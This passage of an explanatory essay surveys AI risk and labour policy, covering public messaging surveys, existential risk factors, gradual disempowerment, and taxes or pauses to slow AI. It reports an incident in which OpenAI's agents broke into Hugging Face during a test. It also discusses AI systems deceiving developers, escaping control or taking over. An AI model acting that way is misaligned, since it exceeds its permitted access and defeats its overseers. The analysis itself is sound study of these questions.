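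Their search data fit the theory. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. If attention to extinction had crowded out everything else, a single death would probably not have attracted so much more interest.

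Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people act. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, participants saw four of the 18 messages at random and chose the ones most and least likely to make them take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can rate everything as important.

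Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children came second and were the most consistent. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say that they belong to the AI safety community and that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They therefore had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last, though organisations that advise on communication may benefit if campaigners conclude that they need better messages.

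Each theme had only three messages, so one bad sentence can also distort a score. Mental health did poorly largely because people disliked a message in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The scores are relative too, so last place does not mean that the extinction messages moved nobody. A year later, Coxon's warning spread very widely, which shows that extinction can hold the public's attention, but not whether the people who saw the warning then contacted a representative.

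Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about present harms will lead to laws that also protect against catastrophe. Outrage over chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead governments to require safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A regulator with the power to test a chatbot for dangerous advice could later test whether a model deceives its developers. The researchers compare this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into a lasting environmental policy, but they call the comparison a heuristic and not a prediction. They warn that campaigns may achieve only parental controls or content warnings, which would calm the public without making regulators more capable. Companies might also dismiss the whole subject as a moral panic.

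The survey did not test this hope, because participants chose between messages, not laws. An experiment could test it by showing each of three groups a different message, about jobs, children or extinction, and then asking all of them whether governments should license the most powerful models. The answers might well differ by theme. Worry about children leads fairly directly to calls for safety tests before release, while worry about jobs may lead to calls for retraining or wage support, neither of which would restrain a misaligned system. In the researchers' focus groups, people who cared a great deal about their jobs rarely saw the threat from AI as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

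## How near-term harms could lead to existential catastrophe

Some researchers think near-term harms could help to cause an existential catastrophe. These harms could leave society less able to cope with another danger, such as an engineered pandemic or a misaligned superintelligence. They could also build up until civilisation collapses. Even without a collapse, people could lose control of their economies and governments because nobody needs their work any more.

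### Existential risk factors

A common example of an existential risk factor, a term the philosopher Toby Ord uses, is a war between great powers. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive but push countries to develop and use far worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can be a risk factor too, without being anywhere near superintelligent. One chain of events they describe runs through politics:

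1. Recommendation algorithms promote content that makes people angry, because it keeps them on the platform.
2. Voters become more polarised and less well informed.
3. Their representatives become unwilling to compromise.
4. Legislatures fail to pass laws against serious dangers.
5. One of those dangers becomes a catastrophe that a law could have prevented.

Other near-term harms could lead to catastrophe in fewer steps. In a pandemic, people who distrust the authorities may refuse vaccines and ignore quarantine, as many did during Covid-19. An arms race between countries or companies rewards developers who skip safety work, and if they still skip it when they build AGI, they could create a misaligned system that nobody can control.

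The importance of a risk factor depends on how large the original risk is and how much the factor increases it. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that would end civilisation unless governments contained it, and a 10% chance that they would fail, so the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. If public distrust doubled the chance of failure, it would add another 0.1 percentage points. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in ten over the next century. An arms race that raised this from 10% to 12% would add two percentage points, 20 times as much as the distrust, even though it would increase the risk by only a fifth rather than doubling it.

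Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen count connections rather than estimating such effects. They find that AI's effect on relations between states is connected to five of their six sources of existential risk, while AI surveillance of citizens is connected to only one, the risk of a repressive regime that lasts indefinitely. They call this comparison highly uncertain, and a count of connections does not measure their strength. They also mostly leave out AI's benefits. For example, AI might speed up the design of a vaccine by more than distrust slows its use.

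Job displacement is not among the effects they trace, but one of their arguments also applies to it. Covid-19 drew attention away from climate change and nuclear weapons, and a government struggling with mass unemployment might neglect other dangers in the same way.

The early steps in these chains are easier to check than the later ones, but the evidence even for the early steps is thin. Researchers have found little sign so far that AI is causing a general loss of trust. Near-term harm can also make a society safer, as when the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to improve its monitoring. People are more likely to respond this way to a sudden failure with an obvious cause than to a slow decline in trust, because no single event in a slow decline prompts them to act.

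### Accumulative existential risk

Ord has written that an existential catastrophe must by its nature be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, like a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this process to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large effect.

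Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

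Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The earlier harms matter because they leave people less able to cope with a crisis. A family that might otherwise have got through two weeks without power might join the looting if it has no savings and no local government it trusts.

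One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, so a failure in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. World output, for example, was back above its pre-pandemic level in 2021. Connections between countries also help recovery, because a region that still has electricity can send food and spare parts to one that does not.

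For the damage to be permanent, survivors would have to lose the people, knowledge or resources they need to rebuild. Nothing in the scenario would take these away before the wars begin. If those wars involved nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, the weapons would do the irreversible damage, and job losses and deepfakes would be risk factors in Ord's sense. The accumulative view is a useful warning against studying each harm alone, but it does not yet describe a separate way for civilisation to end.

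Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when monitoring risks to the whole banking system. She also calls for computer simulations to test her hypothesis. Without such tests, it is hard to tell whether losing 40% of jobs would bring a society close to collapse or leave it poorer and angrier but still able to recover.

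### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could unfold while the economy is booming. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies and governments that rely on it will outcompete those that do not, and the people they no longer need will find it harder to influence them. This could happen even if no AI seeks power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

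If AI took over a translator's job and then the other jobs she could learn, she would first lose her wages. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so much of the economy consists of workers producing things for other workers to buy. As wages shrank, businesses would have less reason to make what people like her want.

The government then stops depending on her taxes. It pays her a basic income of $20,000 a year, funded by taxes on AI companies. The policy is generous, but she used to bring the government $8,000 a year and now costs it $20,000. When the government relied on income tax, it gained from keeping her healthy and educating her children, but now that it relies on taxes from AI, it may gain more from building power stations for data centres.

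Voters could keep electing politicians who make fewer and fewer of the government's decisions. Ministers might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until neither ministers nor voters can follow the details. AI companies might also spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

She also has little left to bargain with. She cannot strike, because nobody employs her, and threatening to emigrate would not help, because the government would save $20,000 a year if she left. Mass protest has sometimes succeeded because police and soldiers refused to attack the crowd. Automated forces might never refuse, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it began.

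Basic income shows why one system may not make up for another's failure. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would protect people from a failing labour market by making them depend on the state, just when the state needed them less. Culture might not help either. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its own followers tended to die out with them, but that limit would disappear if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves.

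In a milder version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have almost no say. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also models a gradual loss of control that ends with displaced people unable to meet their basic needs.

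Oil states offer a partial test. A government funded by oil revenue needs less from its citizens, and people who pay little tax may be less active in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments lack an incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are far from poor but cannot vote their rulers out. The two countries are therefore better evidence for relative than for absolute disempowerment.

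Norway is a counterexample, since it has large oil revenues and is still a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil in 1969, which supports the recommendation in *Position* to tax AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. But Norway is a weak test of full automation because, like every oil state, it still needs human workers, soldiers and officials.

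### What would make the damage permanent

People have recovered from some past harms because someone needed their labour, an outside power was able to intervene, or a government could not enforce its orders without human help. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, but within a decade employers were short of staff. Nazi propaganda dominated German public life for 12 years, until foreign armies defeated the regime. In August 1991 the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed after Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament.

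Kulveit and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove the limits on how long social harms last. Mass unemployment would last if machines took the new jobs as well as the old ones. A repressive government could last if machines did its policing and every rival state had also become repressive. Propaganda could last under such a government because nobody would be able to contradict it.

The near-term harms do not themselves cause existential catastrophe, because employers and armies still need people. A translator who loses her job in 2026 can suffer badly, but humanity keeps all its means of recovery. The danger from gradual disempowerment depends on AI becoming capable enough to replace people almost everywhere. The more familiar fear of superintelligence also depends on highly capable AI, but gradual disempowerment requires no sudden takeover.

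### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages may vanish but doubts that all of humanity would lose power. People who own shares would still have an income, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to prevent it.

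Davidson therefore expects a small group to become extremely powerful. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power, even though their AI is aligned, is ten times less likely than either such a concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. He calls his notes "very rough" and gives no calculation for the figure.

A translator who owns no shares can influence neither machines nor a few hundred powerful people, so it makes little difference to her which of them controls her income. If the small group could hold power forever, the outcome Davidson considers more likely might also be an existential catastrophe. His objection matters more for prevention, because it suggests watching powerful people at least as closely as the machines.

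Jan Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that shares and taxes protect people only while the state enforces property rights and passes the money on. He also doubted that people with formal power would keep real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. Another participant objected that kings lost their power violently, citing the executions of Charles I and Louis XVI. If that history is a guide, AI would be more likely to displace human rulers by force or the threat of it than by gradually making them irrelevant.

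One of Kulveit's co-authors argued in the same discussion that leaders might see the danger and go ahead anyway. A leader might accept a deal in which he is rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then takes over. Once some leaders accepted such deals, others would have to do the same to keep up. This plausibly answers the claim that self-interest would protect the elite, but it assumes that leaders could not agree on limits, and agreement should be easier among a few dozen people than among billions.

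*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, is more optimistic about ordinary politics. It points out that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Taxes might also distort AI's behaviour less than people's, because an AI may not want leisure. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines people losing this protection after robots become legal persons and outnumber human voters. Legislators could prevent that by never giving machines the vote, but it would be harder to ensure that elections still decided anything important.

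Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both the accumulative and the gradual scenarios for treating the public as onlookers. In these scenarios, each reaction makes the problem worse, whereas real people also organise against what harms them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the results to vary by country, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese state controls its economy more tightly.

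Jedlička's criticism makes it seem less likely that people would lose power gradually without resisting, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička notes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they often have so far. Resistance is more likely to succeed while people can still withhold something others need. Screenwriters, for example, could strike because the studios could not yet make films without them.

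### The checkpoints argument

If people still have this kind of power, they may be able to act before they lose it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a version of this idea that concerns superintelligence:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and lose the ability to switch it off.
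2. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.
3. People can therefore prevent an existential catastrophe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument briefly when he wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Davidson argues similarly about gradual disempowerment. He thinks that because the process is slow, people will understand it much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. He would therefore leave most work on the problem until later and concentrate now on AI takeovers and coups, which might be irreversible.

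A ban on fully automating the economy would have to overcome competition, even though full automation looks like an especially good checkpoint because it would take years and be obvious to everyone. If one translation agency replaces its staff with AI, it can undercut its rivals, who must then do the same or close, even if all the owners would prefer an economy in which people still had wages to spend. Countries face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries gave up the economic benefits of AI to keep people in charge, the countries where people had the least power might end up with the strongest economies.

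Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision whether to build a superintelligence a more promising checkpoint than any later one, but note that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. They also doubt that developers would recognise a dangerous system in time, because AI models have gained abilities that nobody predicted.

The argument could fail even without competition, because people may come to depend on AI so gradually that no moment feels like a checkpoint. Suppose a hospital lets AI schedule its nurses, then order its drugs and later plan its budget. Each step saves money and works well. Ten years later, few of the staff know how to do these jobs, students have stopped training for work they expect AI to take over, and switching the system off would endanger patients. Reversing all the steps at once would now be very hard,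 even though each would have been easy to reverse at the time.

Jobs and wages may also give a late or misleading warning. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines have taken over every task. A theoretical paper, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), describes a threshold beyond which automation funds its own expansion without workers' savings. The paper treats this threshold separately from employment, so the economy might cross it while many people still have jobs.

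Kulveit and colleagues would therefore measure human influence more directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how complex new laws are. Nobody yet knows what level of either would be dangerous. The checkpoints argument is right that people can intervene now, while employers, armies and tax authorities still depend on them, but this doesn't justify its further claim that they can be expected to do so.

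### Which near-term harms matter most for existential risk

If these links are strong, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. The best candidates are harms that make it harder for people to correct mistakes or remove bad leaders, such as distrust of election offices and health authorities, the concentration of AI in a few companies, automated policing, and races in which developers skip safety tests. Other harms have little to do with humanity's survival, however badly they hurt people. For example, a voice-cloning scam can take a pensioner's life savings, but it doesn't make governments and armies less dependent on people.

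Someone who wants to help workers displaced by AI and someone who fears gradual disempowerment may want to spend the same money differently. Retraining a 50-year-old translator may restore her income, but it will not make human workers necessary to the economy of 2040. A law that kept human officers in command of the police could help preserve her power to protest, though it would not restore her income.

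The possibility of gradual disempowerment also affects how to divide funding for work on existential risk. Research on misalignment would not be enough, because every AI could obey its owner while people as a whole lost control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this loss of control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with them, wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knew of no good solution either.

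Even weak links could matter to someone who ranks harms by expected loss. If the $1 billion retraining programme in the earlier example also lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 220,000, perhaps by keeping voters calmer and governments less distracted, this side effect would do as much good as the retraining. No study could detect so small a change, so whether to count it would depend on judgement about which of these causal chains is real.

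## Slowing the adoption of AI so that workers and institutions can adjust

Retraining workers, passing laws and learning to spot fakes all take time, so a society may cope with a change over twenty years that would overwhelm it if it happened in two. Some economists therefore want governments to slow adoption, which is the spread of existing AI systems into use by firms, governments and the public. Such a policy might require a translation agency to pay a tax before replacing its staff with AI, while letting AI companies continue their research.

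### A million jobs in two years or in twenty

Suppose an occupation employs five million people, and AI will eventually eliminate one million of their jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, assume that about 2% of workers retire each year and estimate that another 2.7% move from routine jobs threatened by automation to other work. At those rates, about 235,000 of the five million would leave in the first year without being laid off.

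If the million jobs disappear evenly over 20 years, the occupation loses 50,000 a year, which is fewer than the number of workers who retire. Employers don't have to dismiss anyone, and in the first year they can still hire about 185,000 people instead of 235,000. If the jobs disappear over two years, employers must dismiss about 550,000 people, even if they hire nobody.

Slowing adoption helps less when a whole occupation disappears. If an occupation of one million people lost every job over 20 years, employers would have to dismiss about half of the workers, compared with about 93% if the jobs disappeared over two years.

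American employers lay off or discharge far more than 550,000 people in an ordinary month. Most of them can look for the same kind of work elsewhere, but a translator whose occupation is shrinking has to learn a new one, at the same time as thousands of other translators.

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, models the resulting bottleneck as a queue. If *U* people are trying to retrain and find new work, and the system can handle at most *Z* a year, the number who succeed each year is

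*Z*(1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*))

The figure 1.26 is the yearly rate at which people finish when there is no congestion, based on American training records. If *Z* is 100,000, a queue of 50,000 people produces about 47,000 successes a year, and a queue of 500,000 produces only about 100,000. As the wait grows, more people give up and retire early or live on disability benefits.

In Levy Yeyati's main comparison, machines eventually take over 35% of work tasks whether adoption is fast or slow. If adoption takes 14.6 years to rise from 10% to 90% of that total, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26% if it takes 4.4 years. Each worker displaced at the peak of the slower transition also delays other people in the queue, costing them 1.29 years of average earnings, and the firm that dismissed the worker does not pay for this loss.

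Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the faster path is worthwhile only if full adoption raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%. The gain is 4.1% in one scenario he takes from OECD work and 9.4% in another, so the faster path may or may not be worthwhile. Doubling the capacity for retraining would lower the threshold to 3.4%, which makes better retraining a partial substitute for a slowdown.

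The weak point is that nobody knows how many people a country can retrain in a year. Levy Yeyati set the capacity at 2.6% of the workforce, the peak displacement on the slower path. He also tuned the model to make the slower path match the 8% in American survey data, so only the 26% is a prediction.

### Three models of a temporary tax

Economists usually advise against taxing machines, because machines raise output and a government can tax the extra income instead. Three models support taxing machines while workers adjust: Lehr and Restrepo's, Beraja and Zorzi's (*Inefficient Automation*, 2024), and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's (*Should Robots be Taxed?*, 2017).

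| Model | Why workers need time | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | They chose an occupation when young and cannot change it | 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third, then zero |
| Beraja and Zorzi | They change jobs slowly and cannot borrow enough in the meantime | About 5%, rising to 7% over ten years and falling to almost zero by year 25 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | They change jobs slowly and have no insurance against automation | 7–16% at first, then a gradual phase-out |

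In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, robots replace people in routine jobs and make everyone else more productive. The government wants to support routine workers, but it can see only what people earn. If it is generous to low earners, a well-paid engineer might cut her hours and collect the money too. A robot tax raises routine wages relative to hers, which makes cutting her hours less tempting and lets the government give more. The tax ends after three decades, because by then the older routine workers have retired and the younger ones knew about robots when they chose their occupation. The plan depends on the government ending the tax as promised, though it will always be tempted to extend it for the routine workers of the day.

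Beraja and Zorzi find a reason to tax automation even if the government does not care about inequality. A displaced translator may expect to earn well again in five years, but no bank will lend her enough on that expectation, so money matters far more to her now than it will later. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. Under the best policy in their model, half of the automation takes 22 years instead of 16. Workers in the automated occupation benefit as much as they would from a 0.80% rise in consumption, while other current workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and new generations 0.08%.

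The overall gain is 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi (2022) estimated it at 4% in an earlier draft of *Inefficient Automation*, so the size of the gain evidently depends heavily on how economists build the model.

Lehr and Restrepo apply their model to the automation of routine American jobs from 1986, such as clerical and production work. Without a tax, automation leaves the affected workers 1–3% worse off over time and everyone else 8% better off. The tax turns the affected workers' loss into a gain of up to 1% and reduces everyone else's gain by one or two percentage points. If workers can save, the best policy is to keep the new machines out entirely for about five years so that people can prepare.

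The same model does not support slowing invention. A small tax raises revenue and discourages only those uses of a machine that were barely worthwhile, whereas slower technical progress makes every machine less useful and raises no revenue. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that progress at half the speed would have lowered welfare by 0.42%. But their model leaves out any danger from the technology itself, so the result does not cover systems that might escape human control.

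All three models draw on earlier waves of automation, and their remedy could be much weaker against cheap AI. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a worker in an automated job can earn no more than the machine costs, including tax. If a machine does an hour of her work for $15, a 10% tax raises this limit to $16.50. If AI does it for $2, the same tax raises the limit to only $2.20. Lehr and Restrepo assumed that machines would cut costs by about 30%. Protecting a wage of $20 an hour against AI that costs $2 an hour would take a 900% tax, which is close to a ban.

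### When income support does better

If a government knew exactly whom AI had displaced, it could pay them directly. Lehr and Restrepo agree that this would be better than taxing machines, because it would not hold back production. But these workers are hard to identify. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, and officials must certify that trade was the cause. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that for each dollar of wages lost to trade, payments from this programme rose by less than a cent. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that matching the benefit of their tax with wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average affected worker, and the total would far exceed the programme's budget.

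People can claim unemployment benefits and other general support without proving what caused their job loss. Lehr and Restrepo still find this support poorly targeted, because earlier automation hurt a fairly small group and many other people could work less and claim the money. That objection weakens as AI displaces more people. If AI displaced a third of the workforce, much more of the money would reach those who needed it. Income support is also a better choice than a tax on AI after layoffs have happened, since the tax will not reopen a translation agency that has closed.

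The timing of a tax on AI also matters. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), taxing AI becomes the best policy once people in cognitive jobs, such as office workers, start to consider switching to manual work. The model gives no such reason to tax AI before then.

A government can also combine a tax with support for displaced workers. Suppose ten firms sell to the same customers, and one of them dismisses a worker, who then spends less. The firm bears only a tenth of the lost sales. The tax in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) would charge the firm for the other nine-tenths, and the government could give the revenue to displaced workers.

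### Proposals in the United States

Several bills introduced in Congress in 2026 respond to job losses after they happen. In August, three House Democrats introduced one to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). According to a Chinese news brief, 中财网's *AI若致大规模失业 美议员提案向AI公司征税* (2026), the main AI companies would pay a tax if AI pushed up unemployment, starting at 2–3% and rising automatically with the unemployment rate. It would apply to tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026) reports that the money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

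In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed taxing AI and digital advertising to fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). In October, Senator Ron Wyden proposed paying unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as now, whenever joblessness rises sharply (CBS News, *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*).

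Casar's tax would mainly raise money, and at its starting rate it would do little to slow adoption. If a translation agency can replace a $40,000-a-year translator with AI that costs $4,000 a year, a 3% tax adds only $120 to the cost, and the agency will still dismiss her. The tax would also begin only after unemployment had risen, whereas in the three models it begins before most of the displacement.

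Others do want to change employers' decisions. Bill Gates favours taxes on robots and tokens to deter businesses from replacing people, according to *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a robot tax on employers and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. Beraja and Zorzi mention a few precedents: Nevada introduced a tax on autonomous vehicles, and South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation.

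### Time for voters and institutions

The institutions that keep public information reliable also need time to adjust. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes controlling what AI can do and who can use it from adapting society so that the same AI does less harm. Companies can control access through staged release, which makes a system available to more people step by step. This can also give everyone else time to adapt before the system is widely available.

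A government can deter people from making fake videos of candidates by criminalising election interference. Awareness campaigns, labels that record where a video came from and detection tools can help voters recognise the fakes. If many voters believe a fake video anyway, officials can hold an open investigation or, in an extreme case, rerun the election. Bernardi and colleagues give these measures as examples and make no claim about how well they work.

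The evidence on such measures is mixed. Few people play the AI-generated music that Deezer labels and filters, and in one experiment fact-checking cancelled the liar's dividend. But a general warning about AI-generated information did little to counter a misleading article. People probably need specific habits, such as checking a registration deadline with the election office, more than general suspicion. None of these results shows that people form such habits more readily when a technology spreads slowly.

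Staged release is more clearly useful against mistakes that a developer can correct. If election offices could try a new chatbot three months before the public, they could ask it about their own deadlines and report the errors. Chatbots' error rates fell between late 2025 and early 2026, at least on routine questions, which suggests that developers can fix many of these errors.

The head start from a staged release may be short. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A propagandist who can download a good enough model doesn't have to wait for a staged release. Delay also achieves little unless people use the time to adapt. For example, fewer pedestrians die on British roads than in the past partly because governments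 set speed limits and ran safety campaigns.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same framework to a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. In this case, slower adoption could reduce existential risk as well as near-term harm. A hospital that hands over its scheduling and budgeting to AI slowly has more time to notice what it is losing and to keep staff who can still do the work. Across the economy, people would keep their bargaining power for longer, and legislators would have more time to protect it.

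### The costs of waiting

If an AI system for diagnosing cancer would save 1,000 lives a year, keeping it out of hospitals for five years would result in 5,000 preventable deaths. A government could exempt medicine and slow only uses that replace workers who couldn't find other jobs. But the exemption would be hard to define, since the same system might both find tumours and replace radiologists.

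Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* objects that investment in machines raises productivity and wages. It cites a review of 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 in which robots tended to raise both without changing total hours worked, though some evidence suggested they harmed low-skilled workers. Automation also raises output in the three models, and their taxes end once the affected workers have retired or changed jobs. National averages also don't show whether the people who lost jobs found new ones. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo add that automating the last tasks a firm automates brings little extra productivity but still displaces workers, so discouraging firms from automating them sacrifices little productivity.

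A country that slows AI adoption alone may lose business to countries that don't. If German agencies must keep their translators while Irish agencies use AI, customers can send their documents to Ireland, and the German translators lose their jobs anyway. A bus company cannot move its routes abroad, so a tax on driverless buses carries less of this risk. But much of the office work most exposed to AI is also easy to send abroad. Slowing the automation of this work would probably require agreement between countries or a tax on imported services.

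Governments would also have to distinguish automation from assistance. The same program may help a translator draft faster and allow her agency to dismiss some of her colleagues. *The AI Layoff Trap* acknowledges that its tax requires the government to observe how much each firm automates, and suggests that records of AI purchases could help.

Employers' own statements are unlikely to be enough to identify layoffs caused by AI. Since March 2025, New York State's form for reporting mass layoffs has included a checkbox for whether AI was involved. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) reports that by late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Perhaps AI causes very few layoffs, or perhaps employers prefer not to admit it. A tax would give them another reason not to report AI's role.

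Taxing labour and machines equally avoids this problem, because the government doesn't need to know what a machine replaced. Gates complains that the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower taxes on labour could raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts the United States made between 2000 and 2018. Equal taxation would remove the tax incentive to automate, but it would not slow a firm that saves 90% by using AI.

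### Is adoption already slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society, according to *Lab vs. Life*. If they are right, workers may already have much of the time that an automation tax is meant to give them.

Their main example is software engineering, where AI has spread unusually fast and regulation is light. In a study of 100,000 developers that they cite, AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and take responsibility if it fails. Firms also have good reason to keep people who understand their systems, and they can shrink a team through normal turnover within a few years, which is the slow path of the worked example without a tax.

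Turnover does not protect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI. Judging by the American payroll data, much of a slowdown like this probably falls on people looking for their first job.

Jobs can also disappear faster than AI spreads, because managers may cut them before the technology can do the work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI.

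Experts disagree about how soon AI will be able to do many work tasks reliably. The Carnegie Endowment places Narayanan, Kapoor and Acemoglu among those who expect it to take more than ten years. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman are among those who expect it within five to ten years. Levy Yeyati notes that generative AI has already entered workplaces faster than personal computers did.

A tax with an automatic trigger, like Casar's, suits uncertainty about the pace of adoption better than a fixed one, provided the rate can rise far enough to affect employers' decisions. A heavy tax would delay useful technology for little benefit if adoption stays slow, but if adoption speeds up, a legislature that starts writing a law after mass layoffs may finish too late.

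Narayanan and Kapoor want people to stay in charge of important decisions even if AI becomes reliable enough to make them. They think liability law and industry regulations slow adoption, and that governments would control AI's effects better by strengthening these rules than by trying to slow the development of its abilities. Competition would put pressure on the rules, because a firm that let AI check its own work could charge less than one that paid people to do it. Slowing adoption also limits harm only from systems that people have put to use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so slower adoption by other firms would not have prevented the break-in.

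## Slowing the development of more capable AI

People who fear an AI that escapes during testing, or a superintelligence that nobody can control, want developers to slow down in building more capable systems. The two best-known appeals for a slowdown also mentioned harm to workers.

### The letter of 2023 and the statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories raised near-term and existential dangers together, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job and eventually outsmart and replace humans. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as evidence, but also a paper by Bender and Gebru, who both reject predictions of doom.

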